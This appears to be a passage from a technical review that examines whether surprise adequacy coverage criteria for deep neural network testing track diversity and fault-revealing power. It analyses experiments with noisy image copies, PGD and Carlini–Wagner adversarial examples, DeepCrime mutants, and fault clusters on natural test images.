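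The order of the batches may also have mattered, since it affects how much coverage each one adds, though not the total. The Carlini–Wagner digits came last and raised DSC by only 1.4 points, even though DSA distinguished them from ordinary digits almost perfectly, with a score of 0.99. The four earlier batches may already have filled the buckets these digits would have reached. Adding the Carlini–Wagner digits directly to the original 10,000 would show how far their position accounts for the small rise in LSC.

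Neuron boundary coverage rose by 5.5 points with the same batch. If both criteria measure diversity, their results differ greatly on whether these digits added any. The 2023 repeat showed a similar contrast, with LSC rising by 0.4 points and neuron boundary coverage by 7.6.

### The case for nested suites

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, two of whom helped run the 2019 experiment, defend this kind of design in their 2026 review. They argue that researchers can rarely say which of two unrelated suites is better, because that depends on what they mean by diversity or by a fault. But a suite that contains all of another is at least as strong by any reasonable standard. Researchers can then measure each criterion's sensitivity, meaning how much its score changes when a weaker suite becomes a stronger one.

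This is a fair use of nested suites, and Kim and colleagues had already moved towards it in their 2023 article, which tested how sensitive surprise coverage is to new inputs. They used more networks and included MDSC. Surprise coverage rose by at least 0.1 points in 68 of 69 cases, while coverage under the neuron criteria rose by that much in 79 of 100. They concluded that surprise coverage is more sensitive than the neuron criteria.

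The comparison is less favourable to LSC when judged by the size of the rise. On the network for house numbers, strong neuron activation coverage rose from 27.2% to 89.6%, while LSC rose from 43.3% to 78.0%. It is not obvious which of the two comparisons to prefer, because a percentage point means something different for each criterion.

Researchers could complete the design by adding a branch that grows at the same rate with ordinary inputs. For MNIST, they could start with 5,000 of the test images and reserve the other 5,000. At each step, they would add 1,000 adversarial examples to one branch and 1,000 reserved images to the other. Both branches would consist of nested suites and match in size at every step, so the difference in coverage between them would show how much of the coverage is due to unfamiliar inputs. Repeating this with different random splits would show how much the difference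 varies by chance, and shuffling the order of the adversarial batches would remove the advantage of being added first.

Testing for diversity requires a third branch, whose added inputs have the same surprise scores as the adversarial examples but closely resemble one another. Surprise coverage would rise equally in this branch and the adversarial one, because it depends only on the scores. A separate measure of the differences between inputs would show how much diversity surprise coverage does not capture.

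## The test with noisy copies of 100 inputs

Yuan and colleagues tested whether coverage criteria would give low scores to test suites with very similar inputs. Each suite contained thousands of noisy copies of only 100 inputs. The experiment appeared in the paper that introduced their own score, NLC, so they had an interest in the older criteria doing badly. Even so, it tests the link between coverage and diversity more directly than the 2019 experiment did.

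### Three suites and an expected ranking

For CIFAR-10, the real set was the 10,000 ordinary test images. To make a copied set, Yuan and colleagues picked 100 of these at random and added white noise, a separate small random change to each value in the image. They kept every change between −0.1 and 0.1 so that the pictures would still look the same. They made 10,000 noisy images, or about 100 copies of each original. They made another copied set of 100,000 images the same way.

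Nobody knows what coverage a given suite should have, and different criteria use different scales, so Yuan and colleagues checked only the order of the three suites. They expected the real set to score highest, because it contains 10,000 different, meaningful pictures. They expected the larger copied set to come second and the smaller one last.

The expected order of the two copied sets is hard to justify by diversity. A thousand noisy copies of each picture are hardly more varied than a hundred, so a criterion that scores the larger set much higher may just be measuring size. It is fairer to compare the real set with the smaller copied set, since both contain 10,000 images.

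The published tables give the increase over coverage by the training data, so they count only buckets that the training images had left empty. These are the results for the ResNet network on CIFAR-10:

| Criterion | Bucket width | Real set | Ten-times copies | Equal-size copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSC | 1 | 196 | 628 | 423 |
| LSC | 10 | 44 | 69 | 83 |
| LSC | 100 | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| DSC | 0.01 | 489 | 3,478 | 831 |
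| DSC | 0.1 | 146 | 426 | 307 |
| DSC | 1 | 34 | 39 | 54 |
| MDSC | 1 | 422 | 987 | 675 |
| MDSC | 10 | 73 | 93 | 100 |
| MDSC | 100 | 7 | 10 | 9 |

The real set came last in every row except one, where it tied with the larger copied set. With DSC buckets 0.1 wide, the copied set of equal size filled more than twice as many new buckets as the real set, so suite size can't explain the gap. Real noisy copies also spread over many buckets, which makes the invented suite of ten noisy digits that reached 100% coverage plausible.

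### Why the copied sets change places

Which of the two copied sets scores higher depends on the bucket width. For LSC, the larger set scores 628 and the smaller 423 when buckets are 1 unit wide, but the larger scores 69 and the smaller 83 when buckets are 10 units wide. For DSC, the larger set scores higher at a width of 0.1 and lower at a width of 1. For MDSC, the larger set scores higher, then lower, then higher again as the width changes.

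The LSC counts suggest that this happened because the larger set's scores are densely packed, while the smaller set's are sparser and cover a longer stretch of the scale. Narrow buckets would then favour the larger set and wide buckets the smaller one, as with the invented suites C and D. The larger set filled about nine narrow buckets for every wide one (628/69), and the smaller set filled about five (423/83). These ratios are rough, because some of the new narrow buckets may lie inside wide buckets that the training images had already reached.

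The reversals also mean that the larger copied set can't have contained the smaller one, because surprise coverage can't fall when a suite gains inputs. Yuan and colleagues probably picked a new 100 pictures for each set. Ten times as many draws from the same pictures should fill at least as many buckets on average, yet the larger set reached only 39 DSC buckets to the smaller set's 54. If the pictures did differ, the gap between the copied sets reflects chance in which pictures were picked as well as the sets' sizes. The tables give one count per suite, so readers can't tell how much the gap would change with another draw.

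### Other networks, text and generated images

Yuan and colleagues repeated the comparison with VGG and MobileNet and with ImageNet photographs. DSC and MDSC failed to produce results on ImageNet. The finest LSC buckets there were 100 wide instead of 1:

| Network and images | Criterion and width | Real set | Ten-times copies | Equal-size copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | LSC, 1 | 400 | 1,153 | 671 |
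| MobileNet, CIFAR-10 | LSC, 1 | 164 | 553 | 574 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | DSC, 0.1 | 253 | 4,983 | 565 |
| MobileNet, CIFAR-10 | DSC, 0.1 | 148 | 1,276 | 460 |
| ResNet, ImageNet | LSC, 100 | 1,475 | 2,095 | 1,373 |
| VGG, ImageNet | LSC, 100 | 1,243 | 2,070 | 1,028 |
| MobileNet, ImageNet | LSC, 100 | 2,028 | 3,118 | 1,858 |

Across all networks, criteria and widths, there are 36 comparisons on images. The real set scored lowest in 28 and never scored highest. It beat the equal-size copies in five, all for LSC on ImageNet.

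Surprise coverage did somewhat better on text. The network in this test classified IMDB film reviews as favourable or unfavourable. Since white noise can't be added to words, Yuan and colleagues made the copies by shuffling the words of 100 reviews. With LSC buckets 1 unit wide, the real reviews filled 306 new buckets, clearly more than the 214 filled by the equal-size copies but slightly fewer than the 314 filled by the ten-times copies. DSC gave the full expected order at a width of 0.1, with 25 buckets for the real reviews, 24 for the larger copied set and 18 for the smaller one. At a width of 0.01 the larger copied set led the real reviews by 185 to 176, and at a width of 1 all three sets filled four buckets.

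A further test used BigGAN, a network that generates a picture from a class label and a list of random numbers. Yuan and colleagues compared a full suite of inputs to BigGAN with reduced suites that kept only half or a tenth of the inputs in each class, or half or a tenth of the classes. At every width, LSC was higher for the full suite than for the halves, and higher for the halves than for the tenths. This is weak evidence that LSC is linked to diversity, because counting the different inputs would give the same order.

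The two smallest suites make a more useful comparison, because they have the same number of different inputs but one draws on every class and the other on a tenth of them. For the version of BigGAN trained on CIFAR-10, LSC with the narrowest buckets was 627 with all the classes and 607 with a tenth of them, so removing nine tenths of the classes reduced the number of new buckets by about 3%. NLC fell from 654 to 179. On ImageNet, LSC fell by a larger proportion, from 63 to 48.

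### Quantity and novelty

Yuan and colleagues concluded that surprise coverage reflects the number of inputs and their dissimilarity from the training data more than their diversity. The equal-size comparison supports the claim about dissimilarity. Noise can move a picture's activation trace away from the training traces, and each copy may move a different distance and fall into a different bucket. The evidence on quantity is less direct because the two copied sets probably started from different pictures, though the larger set had higher coverage in 29 of the 36 image comparisons.

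A defender could answer that surprise coverage is supposed to respond to novelty. Noisy copies with a wide range of surprise scores are diverse in the original sense, as Guo and colleagues describe it, even if they all show the same 100 objects. But this makes the link between surprise coverage and diversity true by definition, and it doesn't assure a tester that the suite contains many different things.

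Results for another criterion in the same tables show how much the outcome of this test depends on reducing each trace to one score. Cluster-based coverage, from a tool called TensorFuzz, puts neuron outputs into separate clusters if they are more than a set distance apart and counts the clusters. It therefore compares traces with one another, so two traces in opposite directions can count separately. It scored the real set higher than the equal-size set of copies in 16 of 18 image comparisons. Some of the leads on CIFAR-10 were tiny, such as 22 clusters to 21, but one on ImageNet was 14,532 to 2,148. Yuan and colleagues had no reason to favor this criterion, which competes with their own.

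The experiment subtracts the buckets filled by the training data, which limits what it shows about surprise coverage as Kim, Feldt and Yoo defined it. The subtraction favours suites that differ from the training data. Suppose a real set fills 300 buckets, 280 of which the training images also fill, and a copied set fills 100, 40 of which the training images also fill. Ordinary coverage is three times as high for the real set, but the increase over the training data is 20 buckets for the real set and 60 for the copies. Real test images come from much the same source as the training images, so the subtraction could affect them more than the copies. NLC still produced the expected ranking in the same tables, so the subtraction doesn't make that ranking impossible.

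The other limitation is the missing upper bound. The higher of Kim, Feldt and Yoo's two DSA bounds for CIFAR-10 was 2.5, and only 25 buckets of width 0.1 fit below it. So at least 121 of the real set's 146 new DSC buckets on ResNet must lie above that bound, along with at least 401 of the larger copied set's 426 and at least 282 of the smaller one's 307. The bound was for a different network and may not suit ResNet, but most of the DSC result comes from scores that the original formula would probably have ignored.

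On VGG, the larger copied set filled 1,195 new buckets of width 1, so at least one score was above 1,194. Such a high score doesn't necessarily mean that the picture is very strange, because the denominator of DSA can be tiny. If it is 0.002, a copy 3 units from its reference point scores 1,500. An upper bound on the scores would exclude these cases, and the three suites could rank differently below that bound.

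### Can anyone say which suite is more diverse?

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues object to the ranking itself. They define diversity as how well the tests in a suite can be told apart, and point out that this depends on how one measures difference. A tester could compare images by their pixels, which partly matches what people see, or by their internal representations in an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and reconstruct images. Distances between those representations can correspond to changes in meaning. Test Set Diameter, a measure from ordinary software testing, is based on how much better inputs compress together than separately. A tester could also compare the outputs of the neurons in the network under test.

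Noisy copies of 100 pictures could be near-duplicates by one of these measures and varied by another. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues argue that the expected ranking may therefore not always hold.

They add that even a correct ranking by diversity would not settle which suite should have higher coverage, because a suite of very different corner cases could leave most ordinary cases untested. The point is reasonable for coverage in general, but it weakens the 2019 argument that surprise coverage reflects diversity because it agrees with other coverage criteria.

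### The activation-histogram counterexample

To support their objection, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues compared suites of CIFAR-10 images by their activation histograms. Pasini, Kim and Tonella (2026) explain how to build such a histogram in *Detecting Trojaned DNNs via Spectral Regression Analysis*. A researcher normalises the neurons' outputs, divides the range into a fixed number of bins and calculates the share of outputs in each. The histogram does not record which neuron produced which output. This helps Pasini and colleagues compare successive versions of a network to detect hidden malicious behaviour, because retraining can change individual neurons' outputs a great deal, while the overall distribution tends to be more stable.

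The 2026 reply measured the gap between two average histograms by the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If *pᵢ* and *qᵢ* are the shares in bin *i*, and *mᵢ* is the average of the two, then

JS(*p*, *q*) = ½ Σ *pᵢ* ln(*pᵢ*/*mᵢ*) + ½ Σ *qᵢ* ln(*qᵢ*/*mᵢ*).

The divergence is 0 for identical histograms and ln 2, or about 0.69, for histograms with no bin in common.

The researchers sorted the test images into 100 clusters with similar histograms and chose the image nearest the centre of each. They then made noisy copies of these 100 well-spread images. For contrast, they made copies of 100 images from a single cluster. They repeated the experiment on 20 separately trained networks and compared each suite with the full test set:

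| Suite | Divergence from the full test set |
|---|---|
| The 100 well-spread images | 2.18 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Random sampling, on average | 5.87 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Noisy copies of the 100 well-spread images | 7.95 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Noisy copies of 100 images from one cluster | 1.14 × 10⁻² |

To get a sense of scale, suppose there were only two bins and the full test set's outputs were split equally between them. A suite with a split of about 51.3% to 48.7% would have a divergence near 7.95 × 10⁻⁵, while a split of about 65% to 35% would give a divergence near 1.14 × 10⁻². Kim, Humbatova and colleagues concluded that copies of well-chosen images keep most of the test set's diversity, and that copied suites "do not have to be less diverse".

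They also tried a method that groups inputs in a simplified representation and measures how many groups a suite reaches. It divided the CIFAR-10 test images into 40 groups, so a suite of 40 images, one from each group, matched the full test set on this measure. Yuan and colleagues had picked their 100 images at random. If the groups were equally large, 100 random images would reach about 37 groups on average, slightly fewer than the full set.

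### What the counterexample establishes

The divergence measures how closely a suite's average histogram matches that of the full test set, not how much the suite's inputs differ from one another. Suppose a network has two neurons, and half of the pictures in the test set have the trace (0, 1) and the other half (1, 0). Half of all the outputs are then 0 and half are 1. A suite of 100 identical copies of one picture with the trace (0, 1) has the same histogram, so its divergence is 0. By the reasoning of the reply, this suite would keep all of the test set's diversity, although it contains only one distinct picture.

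The measure also means that no suite can beat the full test set, because the full set's divergence from itself is 0. The suites of noisy copies come close, but the full set still ranks first, as Yuan and colleagues had assumed. There is also no sign that the noise added diversity, since the 100 well-spread images were closer to the full test set before the researchers made noisy copies of them than afterwards.

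The reply is more convincing on the choice of images. Copies of images from a single cluster were about 143 times as far from the full test set as copies of the well-spread images, so "noisy copies of 100 images" can describe very different suites. This difference undermines any ranking that treats all such suites as equivalent, and it fits the evidence that Yuan and colleagues' two copied sets came from different draws.

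But Kim, Humbatova and colleagues did not calculate surprise coverage for any of these suites, so the experiment can't show that surprise coverage tracks diversity. If a copied suite is almost as diverse as the real set, as their measure indicates, a criterion that tracks diversity should give the two similar scores. Yet with DSC buckets 0.1 wide on VGG, the equal-size copies filled 2.2 times as many new buckets as the real images, and the ten-times copies filled almost 20 times as many.

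The reply's own suites would make a better test. Researchers could calculate surprise coverage for copies of the 100 well-spread images and for copies of 100 images from one cluster, using the same number of copies, noise and buckets for both. The first suite should score higher if surprise coverage reflects the variety of the original images. If the second scored higher because its cluster contained unusual images, surprise coverage would reflect novelty instead.

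## Suites of adversarial and nearly adversarial inputs

Surprise coverage might still be higher for test suites that expose more errors, even if it is a poor guide to diversity. Yuan and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by comparing ordinary test images with adversarial examples, nearly all of which the network gets wrong. They then altered some images by the same methods without changing the network's predictions, to see whether the errors or the alterations had raised coverage.

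### Two attacks on three networks

The projected gradient descent (PGD) attack changes an image in many small steps. Each step lowers the probability the network gives the correct answer, and the total change stays within a fixed limit. The Carlini–Wagner (CW) attack searches for the smallest change that alters the prediction. Both attacks succeeded on more than 98% of images, whereas the networks misclassified fewer than 8% of ordinary test images. Yuan and colleagues therefore expected any criterion that tracks errors to give the adversarial suites higher coverage.

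They made the adversarial examples from the 50,000 training images. An altered training image still shows the same cat or lorry, so new coverage can't come from new subject matter. But these suites are five times as large as the test set. Yuan and colleagues also ran PGD on the test images, which removes most of the difference in size. The counts below exclude buckets that the unaltered training images had already filled. The bucket widths are 10 for LSC and MDSC and 0.1 for DSC.

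| Network | Suite | LSC | DSC | MDSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | Ordinary test images | 44 | 146 | 73 |
| ResNet | CW, from training images | 0 | 336 | 0 |
| ResNet | PGD, from training images | 115 | 785 | 372 |
| ResNet | PGD, from test images | 0 | 590 | 323 |
| VGG | Ordinary test images | 79 | 253 | 208 |
| VGG | CW, from training images | 0 | 949 | 0 |
| VGG | PGD, from training images | 222 | 5,901 | 1,461 |
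| VGG | PGD, from test images | 0 | 3,044 | 917 |
| MobileNet | Ordinary test images | 36 | 148 | 176 |
| MobileNet | CW, from training images | 0 | 452 | 0 |
| MobileNet | PGD, from training images | 65 | 3,648 | 97 |
| MobileNet | PGD, from test images | 0 | 2,808 | 86 |

DSC was higher for the adversarial suite in all nine comparisons, and suite size can't explain the results for PGD on test images. MDSC was higher in four comparisons and LSC in three.

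The missing upper bound affects this result, as it did in the experiment with noisy copies. At least 760 of the 785 DSC buckets for PGD on ResNet lie above 2.5, the higher of Kim, Feldt and Yoo's two bounds for CIFAR-10. With that bound, the gap between 146 and 785 would disappear, and either suite could have the higher coverage.

Cluster-based coverage, which compares traces with one another, gave the opposite result. On ResNet, the test images produced 55 new clusters, the PGD images 29 and the CW images 5, although the adversarial suites were larger. The adversarial images may be far from the training data as measured by DSA but still resemble one another, or the training images they came from.

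### Why LSC may have recorded nothing

Yuan and colleagues attributed the MDSC zeros for CW to the attack's hard-to-detect changes. They suspected a numerical fault in LSC because they saw infinite values while computing it.

LSA can become infinite because of the bell-shaped bumps in its density estimate. In the formula given in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), a bump of width *h* has, at distance *d* from its centre, a height proportional to

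exp(−*d*²/2*h*²).

In the usual double-precision arithmetic, a computer rounds this to zero once *d*²/2*h*² exceeds about 745, which happens when *d* is about 39 times *h*. If every training trace is at least that far away, the computed density is exactly zero. The score is minus the logarithm of the density, so it is infinite and has no bucket number. Software that skips such scores leaves out the inputs furthest from the training data.

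Yuan and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples cause this by producing very large neuron outputs, but their figures don't fully fit that explanation. On ResNet, PGD examples reached 13.8% of the targets for neuron outputs outside the training range and CW examples only 3.9%, yet LSC was 115 for PGD and 0 for CW. The CW images may have fallen into buckets that the training images had already filled, as they apparently did for MDSC. An LSC of zero could therefore mean that the images resembled the training images or that they were too different for the software to score.

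### Mixed suites of equal size

Chen and colleagues compared suites of exactly the same size. For each network and attack, they built 500 suites of 1,000 inputs, mixing ordinary and adversarial inputs in random proportions. They then calculated the rank correlation between a suite's coverage and its share of adversarial inputs. They first set the upper bound *U* to the highest score among all the test inputs. Afterwards they lowered it so that the top tenth of scores no longer counted. The table gives the range of correlations over four attacks:

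| Network and images | LSC | DSC | LSC, lower *U* | DSC, lower *U* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, MNIST | 0.91 to 0.92 | 0.46 to 0.74 | −0.23 to 0.08 | 0.07 to 0.17 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | −0.01 to 0.31 | 0.04 to 0.26 | −0.75 to −0.72 | −0.82 to −0.79 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 0.54 to 0.71 | −0.40 to −0.21 | −0.86 to −0.83 | −0.58 to −0.50 |
| ResNet-32, CIFAR-100 | −0.25 to −0.16 | −0.74 to −0.69 | −0.13 to −0.05 | −0.81 to −0.76 |

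With the original bound, LSC was an excellent indicator of the share of adversarial digits in a suite. On CIFAR-100, suites with more adversarial images usually had lower DSC.

Chen and colleagues found two reasons for the weak results. For some networks, such as ResNet-50 on ImageNet, adversarial and ordinary images had similar surprise scores, so no way of counting buckets could have separated them. For others, such as VGG-16, many adversarial images scored higher than ordinary ones, but their scores were so close together that they fell into very few buckets, and converting the scores to coverage lost the difference.

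Lowering the bound *U* changed the correlation for LSC on ResNet-20 from at least 0.54 to at most −0.83. The formula would produce this change if adversarial images have many of the highest scores. Once those scores are above *U*, each adversarial image in a suite takes the place of an ordinary one that might have filled a bucket.

### Perturbations that change no predictions

Adversarial examples differ from ordinary images in two ways, because someone has altered them and because the network gets them wrong. To separate the two, Yuan and colleagues picked 1,000 test images at random and added PGD or CW perturbations that left the network's predictions unchanged. They expected these images to raise coverage a little, but by less than the full set of 10,000 test images. These are the new DSC buckets:

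| Network | 10,000 ordinary test images | 1,000 images, PGD perturbation | 1,000 images, CW perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 146 | 463 | 0 |
| VGG | 253 | 1,295 | 52 |
| MobileNet | 148 | 427 | 0 |

A set of PGD-perturbed images one-tenth the size of the full test set filled about three times as many new buckets as the full set on ResNet and MobileNet, and five times as many on VGG. The perturbations added no errors, whereas the full test set contains several times as many mispredictions as a random tenth of it. Yuan and colleagues concluded that DSC is sensitive to the dissimilarity that adversarial perturbations create and does not accurately reflect a suite's power to reveal faults.

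The paper doesn't explain how 1,000 images could fill 1,295 buckets for VGG. The set may have contained several altered versions of each image, or the software may have counted more than one score per image. The ResNet and MobileNet counts are possible, and they support the same conclusion.

For CW, by contrast, the harmless perturbations added no DSC buckets on two networks, while the adversarial examples added 336 on ResNet and 452 on MobileNet. Part of this gap must come from suite size, since the adversarial suites had 50 times as many images. But weaker alterations to the harmless images are unlikely to explain the gap on ResNet, where those images reached 3.3% of the out-of-range targets and the adversarial ones reached 3.9%.

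DSA's definition suggests another explanation. Because the score depends on the predicted class, it can jump when the prediction changes, even if the trace hardly moves. Suppose a network has one neuron, and the training traces are a cat at 0, a dog at 10 and a horse at 11. The network labels a picture at 4.9 "cat". The picture is 4.9 from the cat, and the cat is 10 from the nearest other class, so the score is 4.9/10, or 0.49. If an attack moves the picture to 5.1 and the network now labels it "dog", it is 4.9 from the dog. The dog is only 1 from the horse, so the score is 4.9/1, or 4.9, ten times as high.

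DSC can therefore rise when an attack changes predictions. But the score would jump the same way if the picture really showed a dog and the change had corrected a mistake, because DSA doesn't use the correct label.

The PGD results show that DSC can rise a great deal without any new errors, but neither they nor the CW results rule out that errors sometimes contribute. A closer test would compare two suites with equal numbers of images, altered equally strongly by the same attack, where the predictions changed in only one suite. Ren and colleagues came close to this for *k*-multisection neuron coverage when they compared harmful and harmless changes to texts.

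### Coverage and the power to reveal faults

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues reject both expected rankings because they think coverage and fault-revealing power are different. In ordinary software, a single test that triggers a bug usually covers less of the program than a large suite that triggers none. A suite made only of adversarial examples could likewise find many errors while leaving most ordinary cases untested. They see no reason for such a suite to have higher coverage than 10,000 ordinary images.

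They also defend including perturbed images that don't change the network's prediction. An attack pushes an image towards the boundary where the prediction would change, so the image may end up close to that boundary even if the prediction stays the same. Developers often retrain a network on new data, which can move the boundary slightly, and images close to it are the most likely to change class. A test that the current network passes might therefore catch a mistake in the retrained one.

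Both points are reasonable, and the first is logically true. But it weakens the case for surprise coverage, because testers care about coverage mainly as a sign that a suite will find faults. Groce, Alipour and Gopinath, in *Coverage and Its Discontents*, write that everyone wants to know whether a suite will "detect enough bugs", and that researchers rely on coverage because they usually can't answer this directly. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues themselves say the main goal of a coverage criterion is to ensure that a suite detects all or most faults. They recommend testing criteria on suites with different fault-revealing capabilities, which is what Yuan and colleagues tried to do. The two groups therefore disagree mostly about which suites and which faults make a fair test.

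The boundary argument also doesn't explain the DSC counts. DSA ignores direction, so an image can score high by moving away from the boundary. The argument doesn't justify giving the perturbed images three times the coverage of the whole test set either.

### The 101 seeded defects

To show that harmless perturbations can help find faults, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues used mutants, which are versions of a network with deliberately introduced defects. They generated 101 mutants for CIFAR-10 with the tool DeepCrime (Humbatova, Jahangirova and Tonella, 2021). DeepCrime imitates mistakes that developers have reported, such as wrong labels, missing training data or an unsuitable activation function, and adds each defect before the network is trained.

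A suite "kills" a mutant if it reveals the defect. Since two networks without the defect can also give different answers after separate training runs, Humbatova and colleagues train 20 copies of the original and 20 of the mutant and compare their accuracies on the suite. They count the mutant as killed if the difference is statistically significant at the 5% level and the average accuracies differ by at least half a standard deviation. With 20 copies of each, significance is usually the stricter condition, since it requires a difference of roughly 0.6 standard deviations. For instance, if the copies' accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points, the averages must differ by about 0.2 points.

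The ordinary test set killed 44 of the 101 mutants, and the perturbed set killed 46. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues wrote that this directly contradicts the assumption that the ordinary set is better at revealing faults.

However, Yuan and colleagues used a different perturbed set. They had perturbed 1,000 images and expected a low score partly because the ordinary set was ten times as large. For the mutant experiment, the researchers perturbed "the original test set", which has 10,000 images, but they don't state the size of the resulting set. If they perturbed every image, the two suites were equally large and the experiment provides little evidence about the ranking it was meant to refute. They also don't say which attack they used, although PGD and CW perturbations had given very different DSC counts.

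A difference of two mutants is also too small to show that either suite is better. Suppose each mutant that only one suite kills is equally likely to be killed by either suite. If there were two such mutants, the perturbed set would kill both a quarter of the time. If there were twelve, it would kill at least seven about 39% of the time. The mutants also may not be independent evidence, because several can come from the same kind of defect at different strengths.

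The killing rule adds further noise. Tambon, Khomh and Antoniol (2022), in *A Probabilistic Framework for Mutation Testing in Deep Neural Networks*, trained 200 copies of a healthy digit network and 200 of each of five mutants, which had learned from reduced training data. They repeatedly drew 20 healthy and 20 mutant copies and applied DeepCrime's rule:

| Training data removed | Share of draws in which the rule counted a kill |
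|---|---|
| None | 6% |
| 3.12% | 13% |
| 9.29% | 45% |
| 12.38% | 47% |
| 18.57% | 85% |
| 30.93% | 100% |

A mutant missing about a tenth of its training data had close to an even chance of being killed, though the test set never changed. At the 6% rate, about six of 101 healthy networks would also be counted as killed. If 20 of the 101 CIFAR-10 mutants had an even chance of being killed, a suite's total would vary with a standard deviation of about 2.2 from one set of trained copies to another. Some of that variation would cancel if both suites were run on the same copies, but a difference of two mutants could still easily arise by chance. *Quality-Driven Selective Mutation for Deep Learning* (2026) replaces yes-or-no verdicts with the share of retrained copies on which an input exposes a defect. Reporting such probabilities for both suites would have made the comparison more informative.

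The near tie is some evidence that perturbing the images didn't make them useless for testing, because otherwise the perturbed set should have killed far fewer than 44 mutants. But the researchers didn't calculate surprise coverage for either suite, so the result can't show that a suite with higher coverage kills more mutants. If the perturbed set had three times the DSC of the ordinary one, as on ResNet in the earlier experiment, coverage would have exaggerated a difference of less than 5% in kills.

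There is better evidence that images near the boundary are useful. In *MuFF* (2025), the same five researchers, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, describe how to make a deliberately weak suite by keeping only the test images that the network classifies with high confidence. Humbatova and colleagues found that DeepCrime's mutants distinguish such suites very effectively from full test sets. Images that the network classifies with low confidence therefore account for much of a full test set's ability to kill mutants. But a tester can find those images from the network's confidence alone, without calculating a surprise score.

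### Adversarial examples as stand-ins for faults

When adversarial examples raise a test suite's surprise coverage, researchers can't attribute the increase to errors unless they also test similar alterations that cause no errors. The 2019 experiment by Kim, Feldt and Yoo had no such control, so the increase it reported is not evidence that surprise coverage detects faults.

Adversarial examples also represent a narrow kind of fault. *Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) points out that tests that change each pixel by at most a fixed amount can only reveal a failure to ignore such changes. They can't reveal that a network confuses cyclists with pedestrians in clear, unaltered photographs. 50,000 successful attacks may also share a single cause, as other mispredictions may.

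Another objection to criteria based on network structure, raised in *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (2019), is that adversarial examples occur throughout the regions into which those criteria divide the inputs. If an attacker can find one close to almost any ordinary image, a tester doesn't need to reach new regions to find more.

Seeded defects, or mutants, cover a wider range of mistakes, but they are also substitutes for real faults. Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2025), in *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning*, call the assumption that mutants behave like real faults "largely unverified" for neural networks. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues would prefer to use real faults from developers' work, but note that no comprehensive collection exists.

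They also write that coverage studies have done "little to no evaluation" of inputs that cause mistakes without being adversarial. They overlook work by Chen and colleagues, who built suites of unaltered inputs in 2020, and by Aghababaeyan and colleagues, who tested coverage on natural images in 2021.

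## Surprise coverage and errors on natural test data

Aghababaeyan and colleagues (first released in 2021, final version published in 2023) tested whether surprise coverage helps testers find the mistakes a network makes on unaltered images, which experiments with adversarial examples can't show. They drew 1,800 random suites from standard test sets and checked whether those with higher coverage exposed more faults. Higher LSC was at best a very weak sign of more faults, and higher DSC was no sign at all. A rival measure, geometric diversity, did better, but the study's design may have favoured it.

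### Counting faults in random suites

The study used six pairs of networks and image collections: LeNet-1 and LeNet-5 on MNIST digits, LeNet-4 on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes), a 12-layer network and ResNet20 on CIFAR-10, and LeNet-5 on SVHN house numbers. Accuracy on the test images ranged from 82.9% to 88%.

Aghababaeyan and colleagues counted clusters of similar mispredictions as faults. They used VGG-16, a network pretrained on photographs, to extract 512 features per image, and tried more than 500 settings for compressing and clustering the data. They obtained between 85 and 187 clusters per pair.

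For each pair, they drew 60 random suites at each of five sizes (100, 200, 300, 400 and 1,000 test images). A suite's fault count was the number of clusters with at least one image in the suite. They calculated the rank correlation between the fault count and each score separately for each size, so differences in suite size can't explain the correlations. Six pairs and five sizes give 30 correlations per score.

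For LSC and DSC, they reused the bounds and number of buckets from the founding paper and later studies.

### How geometric diversity works

LSC and DSC compare each image with the training data, while geometric diversity compares the images in a suite with one another. Let *V* be a table with one row of features per image. Geometric diversity is

GD = det(*V* *V*ᵀ),

the determinant of the table that contains the dot product of every pair of rows. To get a dot product, multiply the matching features of two images and add the results. For two images with features *a* and *b*, the formula becomes

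GD = (*a*·*a*)(*b*·*b*) − (*a*·*b*)².

Suppose that pictures have only two features, and that picture A has features (1, 0), B has (0, 1) and C has (0.8, 0.6):

| Suite | Dot product of the two pictures | Geometric diversity |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0 | 1 |
| B and C | 0.6 | 0.64 |
| A and C | 0.8 | 0.36 |
| A and a copy of A | 1 | 0 |

If all three pictures had a surprise score of 0.5, every suite in the table would fill one bucket and have the same surprise coverage.

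Geometric diversity only works if a suite has no more images than features, because three vectors in a flat plane, for example, enclose no volume. For suites of 1,000, the researchers therefore needed a VGG-16 layer with at least 1,000 features. The score also depends on how large the features are. If C's features were doubled to (1.6, 1.2), their direction would stay the same, but the diversity of A and C would rise from 0.36 to 1.44.

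To check that geometric diversity responds to variety, Aghababaeyan and colleagues started with 20 suites of 100 images, each suite drawn from a single class. They then replaced images to add one class at a time, until each suite contained ten. Geometric diversity rose with each added class.

### The correlations with fault counts

The table gives the correlations for four of the six pairs. Each cell lists the results for suites of 200, 300 and 1,000 images, in that order.

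| Network and images | LSC | DSC | Geometric diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12-layer network, CIFAR-10 | 0.04, 0.005, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.03, 0.24 | 0.32, 0.25, 0.29 |
| LeNet-5, MNIST | 0.12, 0.24, 0.19 | −0.10, 0.19, 0.08 | 0.26, 0.33, 0.35 |
| LeNet-1, MNIST | 0.23, 0.18, 0.16 | −0.21, −0.25, 0.06 | 0.39, 0.28, 0.29 |
| LeNet-4, Fashion-MNIST | 0.10, 0.11, 0.07 | −0.19, −0.12, 0.08 | 0.32, 0.30, 0.28 |

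With 60 suites, a correlation has to reach about 0.25 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Aghababaeyan and colleagues found that fault counts had a significant positive correlation with geometric diversity in all 30 cases, with LSC in three and with DSC in none. They concluded that testers who want to find as many faults as possible should not rely on coverage.

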